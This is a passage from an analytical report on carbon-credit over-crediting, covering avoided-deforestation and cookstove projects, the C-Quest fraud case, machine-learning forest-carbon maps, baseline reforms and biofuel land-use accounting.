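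Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Eighteen projects published enough information to count their credits. Their developers expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues could link only about 5.4 million, or 6%, to real additional reductions.

Verra, whose rules most of these projects followed, objected that synthetic controls miss the local causes of deforestation that a project exists to address. A frontier forest beside a new road, for example, may have no close match among unprotected areas. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard et al., 2023), a longer technical critique, argues that the study used unsuitable forest-cover data, matched sites poorly and made calculation errors, all of which biased it against the projects. Mitchard co-founded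 a company that maps forests for carbon projects, so he has a stake in the outcome, though that doesn't make the objections wrong.

Some of those objections are reasonable for individual sites. A poor match can make a good project look useless, and 26 sites are too few to show that every forest project fails. But matching errors would have to be heavily skewed in one direction for the true figure to be close to 100% rather than 6%. The developers' forecasts also came from people who earned more when they predicted more deforestation. Under the method Verra introduced in late 2023, developers no longer choose their own reference regions. Each project instead receives a share of a deforestation forecast for the whole surrounding area, based largely on satellite data.

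### Where gaming ends and fraud begins

The cases so far involve different degrees of blame. A developer who uses an approved default value that later research overturns has made an honest error, or inherited one. A factory that keeps its waste rate high because waste earns it money under the rules is gaming them, but it can do so while reporting every kilogram truthfully, whereas fraud requires a false statement. These cases can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. Kollmuss, quoted in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, said researchers could not prove fraud at the Russian plants and could only point to the timing.

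There is no such doubt about Merlin Thompson, an Oregon man who told the state's clean-fuels programme that his company owned three electric-vehicle chargers, then sold $1.8 million of credits supposedly generated by them. REDD-Monitor's *Merlin Thompson jailed for two years for selling fake carbon credits* reports that he pleaded guilty to racketeering, theft and tax evasion, and that a court sentenced him in August 2025.

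The largest case concerns C-Quest Capital, a cookstove developer whose parent company, CQC Impact Investors, sold credits from projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America. In October 2024 three US agencies announced parallel actions over what the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) describes as a scheme to fraudulently generate about 6 million credits. These were the first federal fraud cases in the voluntary carbon market.

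Some of the facts are settled. According to Larsen, Calabro and Pantano (2024) in *Willkie Farr Discusses Real Fraud Claims for Fake Carbon Credits*, CQC and its former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, each admitted the facts set out in orders that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, issued against them. CQC admitted that it had repeatedly and intentionally given false information to the registry and outside auditors, and it paid a $1 million penalty. Steele also pleaded guilty to three counts of conspiracy. Prosecutors declined to charge the company because it had reported the misconduct itself, co-operated, and agreed to cancel the excess credits.

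The charges against Kenneth Newcombe, the former chief executive, and Tridip Goswami, who ran the company's carbon accounting, remain allegations. In *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, prosecutors describe surveys from August 2021 in Malawi and Zambia that showed about half the savings the company had expected. Prosecutors allege that Newcombe called this "a disaster for us", that Goswami wrote that the only option left was "to 'revise' the survey results", and that the three executives recruited an outsider to fill in forms with the new numbers.

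The registry credited only working stoves, and auditors estimated their number from a sample. Another allegation in the indictment is that employees repaired or rebuilt the broken and missing stoves in the sample, then reported them as operational. Those stoves may have worked when inspected, but they no longer represented the thousands outside the sample, which were left as they were.

Newcombe denies the charges. REDD-Monitor's *C-Quest files for bankruptcy* reports that his spokesperson blamed the accusations on an attempt by an investor, Vision Ridge, to take over the company. The article also reports that Newcombe has terminal cancer and that C-Quest filed for bankruptcy in February 2025. A judge postponed the trial in December 2024 because of his treatment, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*.

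No later verdict is known. In August 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* listed nothing after the indictment, and in November, Peters & Peters' *ESG Enforcement Tracker* showed no outcome for either man and no sentencing date for Steele. Neither record is a full court docket (the database omits even the postponement), so both could be missing a later development.

Verra opened its own review of C-Quest's stove projects in June 2024. After reviewing 22 of the 26, it found 5,004,915 excess credits and cancelled that number at C-Quest's request. Two projects in Malawi accounted for two-thirds of the excess. The 22 projects had received about 15.8 million credits in total, nearly 1.5 times what they should have by Verra's count.

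That is much less than the ninefold excess that Gill-Wiehe and colleagues found, but the two estimates use different samples and answer different questions. Verra calculated what the projects should have received under its own rules, while Gill-Wiehe and colleagues tested the rules themselves. If both are roughly right, the false data in a notorious fraud inflated the credits less than the ordinary assumptions in the formula did. Prosecutors can deal with the false data, but the validity of the remaining 10.8 million credits still depends on the method used to calculate them.

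### How many credits are real?

The broadest estimate comes from Probst and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They pooled 14 studies of 2,346 crediting projects with 51 studies of similar measures that ran without credits. The crediting projects account for almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits issued by then. Fewer than 16% of the credits represented real reductions.

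| Project type | Share of credits matched by real reductions |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| SF6 destruction | 16% |
| Cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction found |

The 16% applies only to projects that researchers had studied, and they may be drawn to projects that look suspicious. It is also not a fully independent check on the cases above, because Schneider, West, Gill-Wiehe and Haya helped produce it, partly from their own earlier studies. The differences between project types are more informative than the average. HFC-23, the most notorious case of gaming, has the best result. Destroying the gas is a real reduction that few factories would have paid for on their own, even if some made extra gas to destroy. Chinese wind farms involved no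 such gaming, but many would have been built without the credits.

Older evidence from Joint Implementation is similarly poor. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged about three-quarters of the scheme's credits unlikely to represent additional reductions. Using the credits may have allowed countries to emit about 600 million tonnes more globally than if they had met their targets at home.

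In Australia the dispute is over projects that claim to regrow native forest on grazing land, mostly without planting trees. Macintosh and colleagues (2024) examined 182 of them and found little sign of regeneration in the areas that had earned credits. Tree cover there rose and fell much as it did on neighbouring land outside the projects, which suggests that the weather caused most of the change. The government's Clean Energy Regulator rejects that conclusion and points to its own checks on regrowth. The Australian Conservation Foundation, a campaign group, revived the dispute in 2026 with *'Invisible forests'*, which presented new research and called for a ban on coal and gas companies using offsets to comply with climate law.

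Elisa Morgera, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and climate change, goes further and doubts that better rules can fix the problem. Summarizing her 2026 report to the General Assembly in The Point's *When carbon credits fail the climate and human rights* (2026), she argues that cheap, poor credits crowd out rigorous ones and that the additionality requirement rewards weak regulation. If a government bans venting a gas, destroying that gas is no longer additional and the country's factories lose their credits, so the government has a reason not to pass the ban. The baseline then influences the policy it is supposed to take as given. Her report also documents harm to Indigenous peoples and rural communities, which the crediting formula does not count. It finds "still insufficient evidence" that credits can help states meet their legal obligations, despite better methods (quoted in Lang,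 *UN special rapporteur warns that carbon markets fail*, 2026). The report is a legal and policy review that draws on existing research, so it adds no new measurement of over-crediting.

Others think the market is getting better. Kenber and Axelsson, who started on opposite sides of the debate, write in *The carbon credits debate is finally shifting from 'whether' to invest* (2026) that they now largely agree on how companies should use credits, and that integrity is "noticeably improving" among both sellers and buyers. Kenber's organization sets standards for companies that use credits, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, much of the damning evidence concerns credits issued under rules that standard-setters have since replaced, and studies of credits issued under the newer rules will take years.

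Some kinds of project have worked. Of the six largest types that Kollmuss and colleagues assessed under Joint Implementation, one had high integrity overall, which was destroying nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, at nitric acid plants. This is probably because the equipment makes no product and saves no fuel, so a plant has little reason to install it unless the law requires it or someone will buy the credits. The baseline is still a guess, but it is much safer to guess that the plant would have kept venting the gas than to forecast deforestation over ten years.

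## Machine learning as the measurer of carbon credits

Cookstove credits were more accurate when developers had to meter the fuel. Forests can't be metered, but satellites and machine learning can estimate how much carbon a forest holds and how much it loses each year. Such software could serve as a *verifier*, a person or system that checks a claim before anyone pays for it. A better verifier might end over-crediting, or it might only shift it to the parts of the calculation that the verifier can't check. The evidence from tropical forests mostly supports the second possibility.

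### From a laser pulse to a credit

Measurement often starts with GEDI, a laser instrument on the International Space Station. It fires pulses at the ground and records the returning light, which analysts use to work out the trees' height and structure. As *HyBiomass* (2025) explains, formulas fitted to field measurements then convert each return into biomass per hectare, with separate formulas for different plant types and regions. GEDI samples scattered spots, so a machine-learning model learns how GEDI's estimates relate to ordinary satellite images and uses those images to fill in the gaps. About 47% of dry biomass is carbon, and a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a hectare with 300 tonnes of biomass holds the equivalent of about 520 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

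Another model compares images from different years to find where forest has disappeared. This measures the loss inside the project, but analysts use control plots to estimate the loss that would have happened without it. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) paired plots inside each project with unprotected plots that were similar in travel time to the nearest town, slope, elevation and distance from degraded forest.

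The loss in the control plots then becomes the baseline. This baseline is *dynamic* because analysts calculate it after the fact, as with the synthetic controls. If the controls lost 2% of their forest over five years and a 20,000-hectare project lost 1%, the project avoided 200 hectares of clearing. At 520 tonnes per hectare, that is 104,000 credits before deductions for leakage and the insurance reserve.

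### How wrong the maps can be

Some errors in biomass estimates are easy to spot. *Biomazon* (2026) describes a GEDI-based map with scattered points above 3,000 tonnes of biomass per hectare, far more than anyone has documented in Amazonian forest. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) discards the highest values, fewer than 1% of the total, as probable artefacts, but warns that discarding them may understate the uncertainty in the stands with the most biomass. It also treats GEDI's estimates as the truth, so a model that matched them perfectly would repeat any errors in them.

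Errors in dense forest are less visible. Once the crowns close, thicker trunks barely change the image from above. A model that minimizes its average squared error then does best by predicting values near the average for closed forest, so its estimates level off. It underestimates the carbon in the heaviest stands and overestimates it in stands that loggers have thinned without opening the canopy. Change is also hard to detect in closed forest. *ECHOSAT* (2026) notes that thinning and the death of single trees lower the canopy much less than large disturbances do.

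Developers can exploit errors like these even when a map is right on average. Suppose a map's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20%. A developer surveys 100 sites on foot and enrols the ten where the map overstates carbon the most. The map will overstate the carbon at those ten by about 35% on average, because the top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. This is worse than the ordinary optimizer's curse, since the developer is selecting on the error itself. Enrolling more sites in the same way won't average out the overstatement. An auditor who consults the same map will find nothing wrong, but ground measurements at randomly chosen points would expose the problem.

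### Why a better map leaves the baseline open

Map errors explain little of the over-crediting so far. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six independent evaluations of 44 forest projects and finds that the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. For 17 projects with enough data, the paper starts from the independent estimate and swaps in the developers' figures one step at a time.

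| Figures used | Median avoided deforestation (% per year) |
|---|---|
| Independent control areas and satellite map | 0.18 |
| Developers' figures for loss inside the project | 0.20 |
| Developers' reference areas instead of the controls | 0.64 |
| Reference areas adjusted for the developers' maps | 0.35 |
| Developers' certified claims | 0.95 |

Replacing the map inside the projects barely changed the result, but replacing the control areas more than tripled it, because developers' reference areas were easier to reach and already less forested than the projects. That leaves the developers' forecasts to explain the final increase, from 0.35 to 0.95. This breakdown is very uncertain with only 17 projects, but nothing in it suggests that sharper images would have prevented the excess.

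Inside 36 projects, the European Union's map showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, while the developers' own maps showed 0.17%. Critics of the independent studies had argued the opposite, that global satellite maps miss deforestation that local maps detect. The gap between the maps closed, but didn't reverse, when Swinfield and colleagues counted degraded forest as forest and included only lasting clearance.

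Their results are kinder to the projects than to the credits. In 36 of the 44, deforestation was lower than in the controls, although the difference was statistically clear in only 12. Nine large issuers account for much of the excess, and without them the ratio falls to about 4. (Thales West, who led two of the six evaluations, is a co-author.)

Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues tested Verra's objection about missing local threats by asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the excess. The strongest factor they could measure was accessibility. In five of 23 projects, their estimate already exceeded the developer's claim. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would explain the excess in five more, and one twice as strong would be enough for 15 of the 23. One three times as strong would still leave six projects with inflated claims. The overall pattern is therefore hard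 to explain away, but the finding for any single project is less certain.

Leakage is even harder to measure. A satellite can record a new clearing 50 kilometres away, but the image doesn't show whether the loggers came from the protected forest. If they did and the clearing lies in a control plot, the baseline rises and the project earns extra credits for displacing them. Some researchers use only distant controls to avoid this. Swinfield and colleagues doubt that distance is always enough, because displaced demand can spread through markets.

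### Ratings from the same images

Buyers can also consult rating firms, which grade projects and sell the results. Some use AI, and MSCI, for example, advertises "AI-powered calculation tools" for its *Carbon Project Ratings*. There is little independent evidence of what such tools contribute. *Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies* (Wawrzynowicz, Krey and Samaniego, 2023), a study funded by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, examined BeZero, Calyx, Renoster and Sylvera. Renoster relied most on algorithms. Models were generally not the main influence on a rating, except in avoided-deforestation projects, where a firm's model of the baseline could change the result considerably. The study did not test the models, and the firms had published too little for anyone to reconstruct their ratings.

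The firms sometimes disagreed widely. According to Trellis' *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims*, Sylvera put one Amazon project in Tier 1, a high rating, while BeZero gave it a C and Calyx gave it a D. The comparison covered only three projects, so it shows that professional raters can reach opposite conclusions about the same forest, but not how often they do.

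Ratings can become targets too. Market participants told S&P Global in *Ratings agencies' roles in carbon removal technologies growing; shaping demand, pricing* (2025) that a high rating was a prerequisite, and the rating firms link quality to revenue. Developers therefore have a reason to learn what raises their ratings. BeZero Carbon expects the EU's securities regulator to oversee its ratings by early 2027.

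### Taking the baseline away from the developer

The most direct fix is to have someone other than the developer set the baseline. Verra's VM0048 method, released in late 2023, does this with risk maps of whole jurisdictions from independent data providers. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) estimates that 15 established Brazilian projects would receive about 40% fewer credits on average, and some of them 90% fewer. Calyx sells ratings, but its rival BeZero also found substantial cuts. A 40% cut to claims that were four times the true figure would still leave them at 2.4 times that figure. Developers also still choose the figure for carbon per hectare.

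Projects that join can be overpaid even when the map is right for the jurisdiction as a whole. Suppose a jurisdiction has ten equal forests, and the map predicts that each will lose 100 hectares without a project. The predicted total of 1,000 hectares is correct, but the losses would be uneven. Five of the forests have good guards and would lose only 50 hectares each, while the other five are near illegal logging camps and would lose 150 each. The owners know which group their forests belong to.

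The owner of a safe forest can enrol, do nothing and earn credits for 50 hectares. The owner of a threatened forest who hires rangers and cuts the loss from 150 hectares to 90 has saved 60 hectares, but earns credits for only 10. If the rangers cost more than those credits are worth, this owner does not enrol. The owners of the five safe forests then collect credits for 250 hectares that nobody saved, although the satellites measured every hectare correctly. Calyx Global points to this weakness in the real maps, which can assign the same risk to a well-protected reserve and to an unguarded forest beside it.

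Developers can also choose when to request verification. By April 2026, some projects had requested it early enough to avoid the new maps for one more round, which the rules allowed. Only three of the five projects seeking verification in Peru were going to use the maps, and probably none of the four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia were.

Swinfield and colleagues want to go further and issue credits only against dynamic baselines. Jurisdictional forecasts still rely on the future resembling the past, and actual deforestation in places without projects has differed from these forecasts by as much as 100%. Researchers have tested matching methods on simulated landscapes, where they know the true answer, and found them reliable. A dynamic baseline would also reduce the windfall in the ten-forest example, provided the data recorded which forests had guards. However, developers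 can't know in advance how many credits they will earn.

Some forest-management projects already work this way. Green Earth's *Verra sets a new standard for forest carbon credits* reports that a project in the central Appalachians received 18,326 credits under a method that compares field measurements from project plots with those from baseline plots.

### Discounts, reserves and auditors

Conservative crediting means issuing fewer credits than the best estimate supports, to allow for error. *An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets* used a synthetic set of projects to simulate a system that issues partial credits according to the risk of each project type in each country. The system outperformed current practice in most scenarios. A uniform discount is much cruder. Taking 20% off claims that are 10.7 times too high leaves them 8.6 times too high. Issuing one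 credit for every eleven claimed would correct the total, but it would also cut credits for the three projects in the Swinfield sample that had claimed too little.

Programmes hold back a reserve of credits, called a buffer pool, to insure against *reversal*, the later loss of stored carbon to fire, drought or disease. When a forest burns, the registry cancels credits from the pool. *Embracing imperfection* puts Verra's pool at more than 70 million tons and points out that it covers only physical losses. No comparable reserve exists for credits that were miscalculated.

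Even for fires, the reserves look too small. California requires a deposit of roughly 20%, and a single project, Colville, lost more than 5.5 million tons of carbon dioxide over three reporting periods, according to CarbonPlan (2023). UC Santa Barbara's *Carbon markets underestimate the risks U.S. forests face from climate change* reports on a later study that used forest plots, satellite data and machine learning to estimate the risks over a century. It found that California's pool would have to be about six times larger. Machine learning suits this task better than it suits baselines, because researchers can check a model against the record of fires and droughts. In Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks*, Danny Cullenward, a co-author of that study who also sits on the expert panel for the United Nations' new carbon market, writes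 that a draft tool for the market would set risk levels by region using a global extension of the same work.

Auditors are supposed to catch what the rules miss, but developers choose and pay them. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles argued in *Science* that such auditors can't vouch for a project's credibility (Energy Connects, *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets*, 2025). Verra replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that Coglianese and Giles misunderstand how third-party auditing works, and a trade body for auditors also rejected the study. The two answered in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* that Verra had not disputed the conflict of interest, and they pointed to studies from many settings in which such conflicts skewed auditors' reviews.

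That is good evidence of a bias, though it doesn't show how much over-crediting would disappear if a registry or public fund paid the auditors instead. Registries also gain from issuing more credits, so a public fund looks like the safer choice. Software raises the same concern, because a developer who can choose between approved biomass maps can pick the one that yields the most credits, just as earlier developers picked generous crediting methods.

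### The cost of strict rules

Developers object that strict rules leave good projects short of money, and arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose a project needs $600,000 a year for rangers and sells 100,000 credits at $6 each. It would have to charge $10 with 40% fewer credits and $66 with one-eleventh as many, and at $66 buyers may go elsewhere. Fontes, Silva and Platts of BeZero warn that some Brazilian projects could become unviable under the new maps unless credit prices rise.

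Many of the researchers who documented the over-crediting share this concern. Julia Jones, a co-author of both 2026 studies, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". She and her colleagues want fewer credits at higher prices. The rangers' wages are a good reason to pay more for each tonne saved, but they don't justify issuing extra credits, because a buyer can use each credit to emit a real tonne. If buyers won't pay $66, a government or charity could pay the rangers directly, without issuing credits.

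## Biofuels and the emissions outside the accounting boundary

An accounting boundary separates the emissions that an objective counts from those it leaves out. Carbon-credit rules try to deduct leakage from forest projects, but early targets for biofuels, which are made from crops or other biological material, mostly counted the fuel itself. In 2003 the European Union set a goal for biofuels to supply 5.75% of its transport fuel by 2010, and it later set a goal of 10% by 2020 (Dialogue Earth, *As palm oil for biofuel rises in Southeast Asia, tropical ecosystems shrink*). The United States adopted its Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007. The standard requires refiners and importers to supply rising volumes of biofuel, about 87% of which has been corn ethanol (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022, *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*).

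The American law requires corn ethanol to emit at least 20% less than gasoline over its life cycle, from the field to the exhaust pipe, including emissions from land-use change. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies this test when it approves a way of making fuel, and it has not routinely updated the land-use figures afterwards, according to Resources for the Future's policy brief *Indirect Land-Use Change*. Once a fuel has passed, suppliers comply by selling gallons, and a gallon of corn ethanol that emits 21% less than gasoline counts as much as one that emits 45% less.

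### Why the crop's carbon is not free

The usual case for ethanol depends on subtracting the carbon dioxide that corn absorbs as it grows. *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008) sets out the standard accounts. In these, growing corn, refining it and burning the ethanol emits 135 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy, compared with 92 grams for gasoline. Subtracting 62 grams for the absorbed carbon dioxide leaves ethanol with about 74 grams, or 20% less than gasoline.

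That subtraction makes sense if the corn is extra plant growth. But if the field was already growing corn for pigs, the plants absorb no more carbon than before, and the pigs need feed from somewhere else. The price of corn rises, so some people eat less pork and some farmers try to get more from their fields. Other farmers plough up grassland or clear forest to grow the missing grain. Economists call this last response indirect land-use change. It can happen on another continent, because farmers there respond to the higher price whether or not they know about the fuel mandate.

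### How long a carbon debt takes to repay

The arithmetic is easiest when a grower clears land for the fuel crop itself. Fargione and colleagues (2008), in *Land Clearing and the Biofuel Carbon Debt*, define the carbon debt as the carbon dioxide that cleared land releases over the first 50 years. The fuel repays it a little each year by replacing petrol or diesel:

payback time = (carbon dioxide released per hectare × the fuel's share) / (yearly saving per hectare)

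The fuel accounts for only part of the emissions from clearing land when the crop also yields something else of value, such as animal feed. For example, clearing a hectare of lowland rainforest in Indonesia or Malaysia for oil palm releases 702 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The biodiesel's share is 87%, or about 610 tonnes. The fuel saves 7.1 tonnes a year, so it takes 86 years to offset that share.

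| Land cleared and fuel produced | Released (tonnes per hectare) | Fuel's share | Yearly saving (tonnes per hectare) | Payback (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peat rainforest, palm biodiesel | 3,452 | 87% | 7.1 | 423 |
| Amazon rainforest, soybean biodiesel | 737 | 39% | 0.9 | 319 |
| US grassland, corn ethanol | 134 | 83% | 1.2 | 93 |
| Lowland rainforest, palm biodiesel | 702 | 87% | 7.1 | 86 |
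| US cropland retired for 15 years, corn ethanol | 69 | 83% | 1.2 | 48 |
| Brazilian wooded savanna, sugarcane ethanol | 165 | 100% | 9.8 | 17 |

Peatland is the worst land to convert for biofuel because growers drain it, and drained peat keeps decomposing. Peat three metres deep can emit for about 120 years, which raises the payback time to more than 840 years. Ethanol from native prairie plants on abandoned cropland repays its debt in about a year, but a policy that pays by the litre treats all of these fuels alike.

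Searchinger and colleagues argue that rejecting fuel from newly cleared land would have little effect, because fuel makers would buy crops from old fields and other farmers would clear new ones to replace the food. In their example of Brazilian sugarcane, the ethanol takes 4 years to offset the carbon released by converting land if the cane replaces only tropical pasture. If the displaced ranchers then clear rainforest for their cattle, it takes 45 years, although the cane field looks the same in both cases.

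To estimate these indirect effects for corn, they simulated an extra 56 billion litres of US ethanol a year in a model of world agriculture. The ethanol used the corn from 12.8 million hectares. Its by-products replaced about a third of the lost animal feed, and higher prices reduced demand slightly. But US corn exports fell by 62%, and farmers around the world began cultivating another 10.8 million hectares, often with lower yields than US farms.

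That clearing releases an average of 351 tonnes per hectare, or about 3.8 billion tonnes in all. The ethanol saves 1.8 tonnes a year on each of the 12.8 million hectares, or 23 million tonnes a year. At that rate, the savings would take about 165 years to offset the clearing, close to the published figure of 167. Over the first 30 years, ethanol would emit nearly twice as much as gasoline.

The 167-year payback time depends on the assumptions. Searchinger and colleagues also tested a much more favourable case, in which better yields supply a fifth of the replacement grain, clearing releases half as much carbon per hectare, and ethanol cuts emissions by 40% before land use is counted. The payback time fell to 34 years, but the mandate would still slightly raise emissions over 30 years.

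### Why the land-use estimates fell

Later models produced much lower estimates. Much of the argument is over how much farmers raise yields when prices rise. Searchinger and colleagues assumed no net effect. Researchers using GTAP, a model of the world economy from Purdue University, assumed that a 1% rise in price raises yields by 0.25%. On that assumption, the 40% rise in corn prices in Searchinger's simulation would raise yields by 10%, and farmers would need less new land.

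According to Resources for the Future, GTAP's estimate of land-use emissions from corn ethanol fell from 27 grams per megajoule in 2010 to 12 grams in 2017. In the 2008 accounts, ethanol emitted 18 grams less than gasoline before land use was counted, so adding 27 grams makes it worse than gasoline, while adding 12 leaves it somewhat better.

Some of the revisions are plausible, such as allowing for farmers who grow two crops a year on the same field. Others are more doubtful. The modellers added a category called cropland-pasture, for land that switches between crops and grazing, which costs little to convert and holds less carbon than forest. GTAP also lets farmers convert only land that people already manage, so it can't show any emissions from clearing wild forest, however high crop prices go. A model meant to measure emissions outside a policy's accounting boundary can therefore leave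 some of them out. Plevin, Jones and colleagues tested such choices in another model, GCAM, and found that they were among the strongest influences on the result (*Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates*, 2022).

The fall in the estimates is weak evidence that the land-use problem is small. The models behind the estimates forecast how markets will respond decades ahead, and nobody has the data to check such a forecast when a government writes the rule.

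### What happened under the US mandate

Lark and colleagues compared American farming from 2008 to 2016 with an estimate of what it would have been under the smaller 2005 version of the biofuel mandate. Expanding the mandate added 20.8 billion litres of ethanol a year and, by their estimate, raised corn prices by about 31%. Farmers planted 2.8 million more hectares of corn each year, and total cropland ended up 2.1 million hectares larger than it would have been.

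The change in cropland released, or stopped the land from absorbing, about 398 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Spread over 30 years of the extra ethanol, this comes to 29.7 grams per megajoule, and nitrous oxide from extra fertilizer brings the total to 38.7. The EPA had expected land-use change inside the United States to reduce emissions by 3.8 grams per megajoule. Replacing its estimate with the new total raises ethanol's emissions in the EPA's accounts from 73.2 to 115.7 grams per megajoule, 24% more than gasoline's. The same substitution puts ethanol's emissions 12.5% above gasoline's in California's accounts, but 3% below them in GREET, a fuel model from Argonne National Laboratory.

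Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues objected to most steps of this analysis in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”* (2022). They examined aerial photographs of two counties and found that much of the "new" cropland had been idle for less than ten years, so it had little stored carbon to lose. They argued that the soil model could overstate carbon losses by a factor of two to eight, and that the life-cycle figures already included the 9 grams for fertilizer. They also argued that ethanol would have grown for other reasons, including a ban on a rival fuel additive.

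*Reply to Taheripour et al*, by Lark and colleagues, says that their land totals came from a federal land survey and that they used the satellite map only to work out what the converted land was like. It says the data behind the soil model included many fields that farmers had cultivated before. It also says that replacing the EPA's land-use figure counted nothing twice, because the EPA's baseline did not include fertilizer emissions from land-use change, and that the 2005 mandate already covered the ethanol needed after the additive ban. The answers on the land survey and the double counting are specific and convincing. The soil question is more open, since both sides agree that direct measurements on this kind of land are scarce.

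Arithmetic can test some of these objections. Removing the 9 grams for fertilizer would leave ethanol at about 107 grams, still 15% worse than gasoline. Halving what remains of the domestic land-use figure would bring ethanol to about 92, roughly level with gasoline. Setting the domestic figure to zero would give 77, 17% better than gasoline but short of the 20% the law requires. So in the EPA's own accounts, ethanol passed only because the agency expected domestic land use to reduce emissions. However, those accounts also include about 30 grams for clearing land abroad. If GTAP's figure of 12 grams for all land use, domestic and foreign, is right, ethanol would pass easily.

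The land-use results depend on the price estimate, which has a wide 95% confidence interval of 5% to 70%. *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study* (Falconi et al., 2022) also argues that the corn prices estimated without the expanded mandate were below the cost of growing corn in 8 of 11 years. Lark and colleagues defend their prices in *Reply to Falconi et al*. The dispute is partly about what prices would have been without the expanded mandate, which, like the baselines for carbon credits, cannot be observed.

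The mandate also increased nitrate leaching from farmland by an estimated 5.3% and phosphorus runoff by 3.2%. Both pollute water, and even a complete carbon account would not include that harm.

### Palm oil and its substitutes

The evidence against biodiesel from vegetable oil is stronger. In *Using Vegetable Oils for Biofuel Accelerates Tropical Deforestation and Increases Carbon Emissions*, Chen, Sexton and Smith (2025) combined price data with satellite maps of Indonesia and Malaysia. They estimate that biodiesel and similar fuels raised palm oil prices by about 21% between 2002 and 2018, and that growers responded by converting an extra 1.7 million hectares of forest to oil palm, about a fifth of all such conversion in the two countries over the period.

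The clearing adds 83 grams per megajoule to the fuel's emissions. Farming, processing and transport add between 35 and 64 grams for palm biodiesel, so the total is at least 118, compared with 97 for fossil diesel. The 90% confidence interval for clearing runs from 49 to 113 grams, and at the very bottom of that range palm biodiesel could still beat fossil diesel. But the estimate leaves out clearing in all other countries, which would push it up. (Smith is also a co-author of the Lark study, so the two are not wholly independent.)

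A Purdue analysis, which Wallheimer described for the university's news service, found that US biofuels had only a minor effect on land clearing in Malaysia and Indonesia. The US National Biodiesel Board Foundation partly funded the analysis. The finding may conflict less with Chen's result than it seems to, because it concerns only US biofuels, while Chen and colleagues studied global demand.

Chen and colleagues also found that banning palm oil from fuel would do little by itself. Because buyers readily switch between vegetable oils, palm oil prices rose about as much when harvests of soybean, rapeseed and sunflower fell as when the palm harvest fell. If a refinery replaces palm oil with rapeseed oil, a food company that used to buy rapeseed oil may buy palm oil instead. Growers then still have a reason to clear forest, even though the refinery's recorded emissions fall.

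### A carbon tax that ignores forests

*The Implications of Limiting CO2 Concentrations for Agriculture, Land Use, Land-use Change* (Wise, Calvin and colleagues, 2009) showed that replacing fuel mandates with a carbon tax can also fail if the tax leaves out some emissions. The study used MiniCAM, an integrated assessment model that divides the world into 14 regions and runs to 2095. The optimizer is a simulated market in which landowners favour uses of land that pay well, power companies favour cheap energy, and prices adjust until supply matches demand.

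Wise and colleagues tested this market under two different taxes with the same limit on carbon dioxide in the air in 2095. The strictest limit they used was 450 parts per million. One tax covered carbon only from fossil fuels and industry, while the other covered all carbon, including that released by clearing forests.

The fossil-only tax makes coal and oil expensive but does not apply to energy crops. A power station that burns these crops and buries the carbon dioxide earns money for removing it from the air, while a landowner who clears forest to grow them pays nothing for the carbon this releases. Energy crops eventually cover more land than all other crops combined, mostly replacing forest, grassland and pasture, and emissions from land rise above 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

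Carbon from cleared land still reaches the atmosphere, so meeting the target requires deeper cuts elsewhere. The tax on fossil fuels has to rise, which makes energy crops more profitable and leads to more clearing. This feedback loop occurs because the target includes all carbon, while the tax covers only carbon from fossil fuels.

| 450 parts per million | Tax on fossil and industrial carbon only | Tax on all carbon |
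|---|---|---|
| Emissions from land, 2005–2095 | 419 billion tonnes of carbon | 24 billion tonnes of carbon |
| Forests | Shrink as energy crops expand | Expand compared with no climate policy |
| Carbon price | High | About 70% lower |

Taxing all carbon reversed the result. Landowners kept their forests because clearing them cost money. Energy crops still grew, but on less land. The 395 billion tonnes saved on land equal about 45% of all emission cuts in that scenario.

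This is probably the clearest example of a model that solves the wrong problem well. The simulation worked correctly, nobody cheated, and both taxes met the target. Under the fossil-only tax, replacing forests with biofuel crops was a cheap way to reduce taxed carbon because the tax didn't cover emissions from clearing land.

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, which depends on how fast crop yields grow and how easily farmers can expand into wild land. Wise and colleagues note that another team, using a different model, found less land-use change in similar scenarios, with more of the land coming from pasture. The universal tax would also require every country to measure forest carbon and charge for it at the same rate as fossil carbon, which would be difficult.

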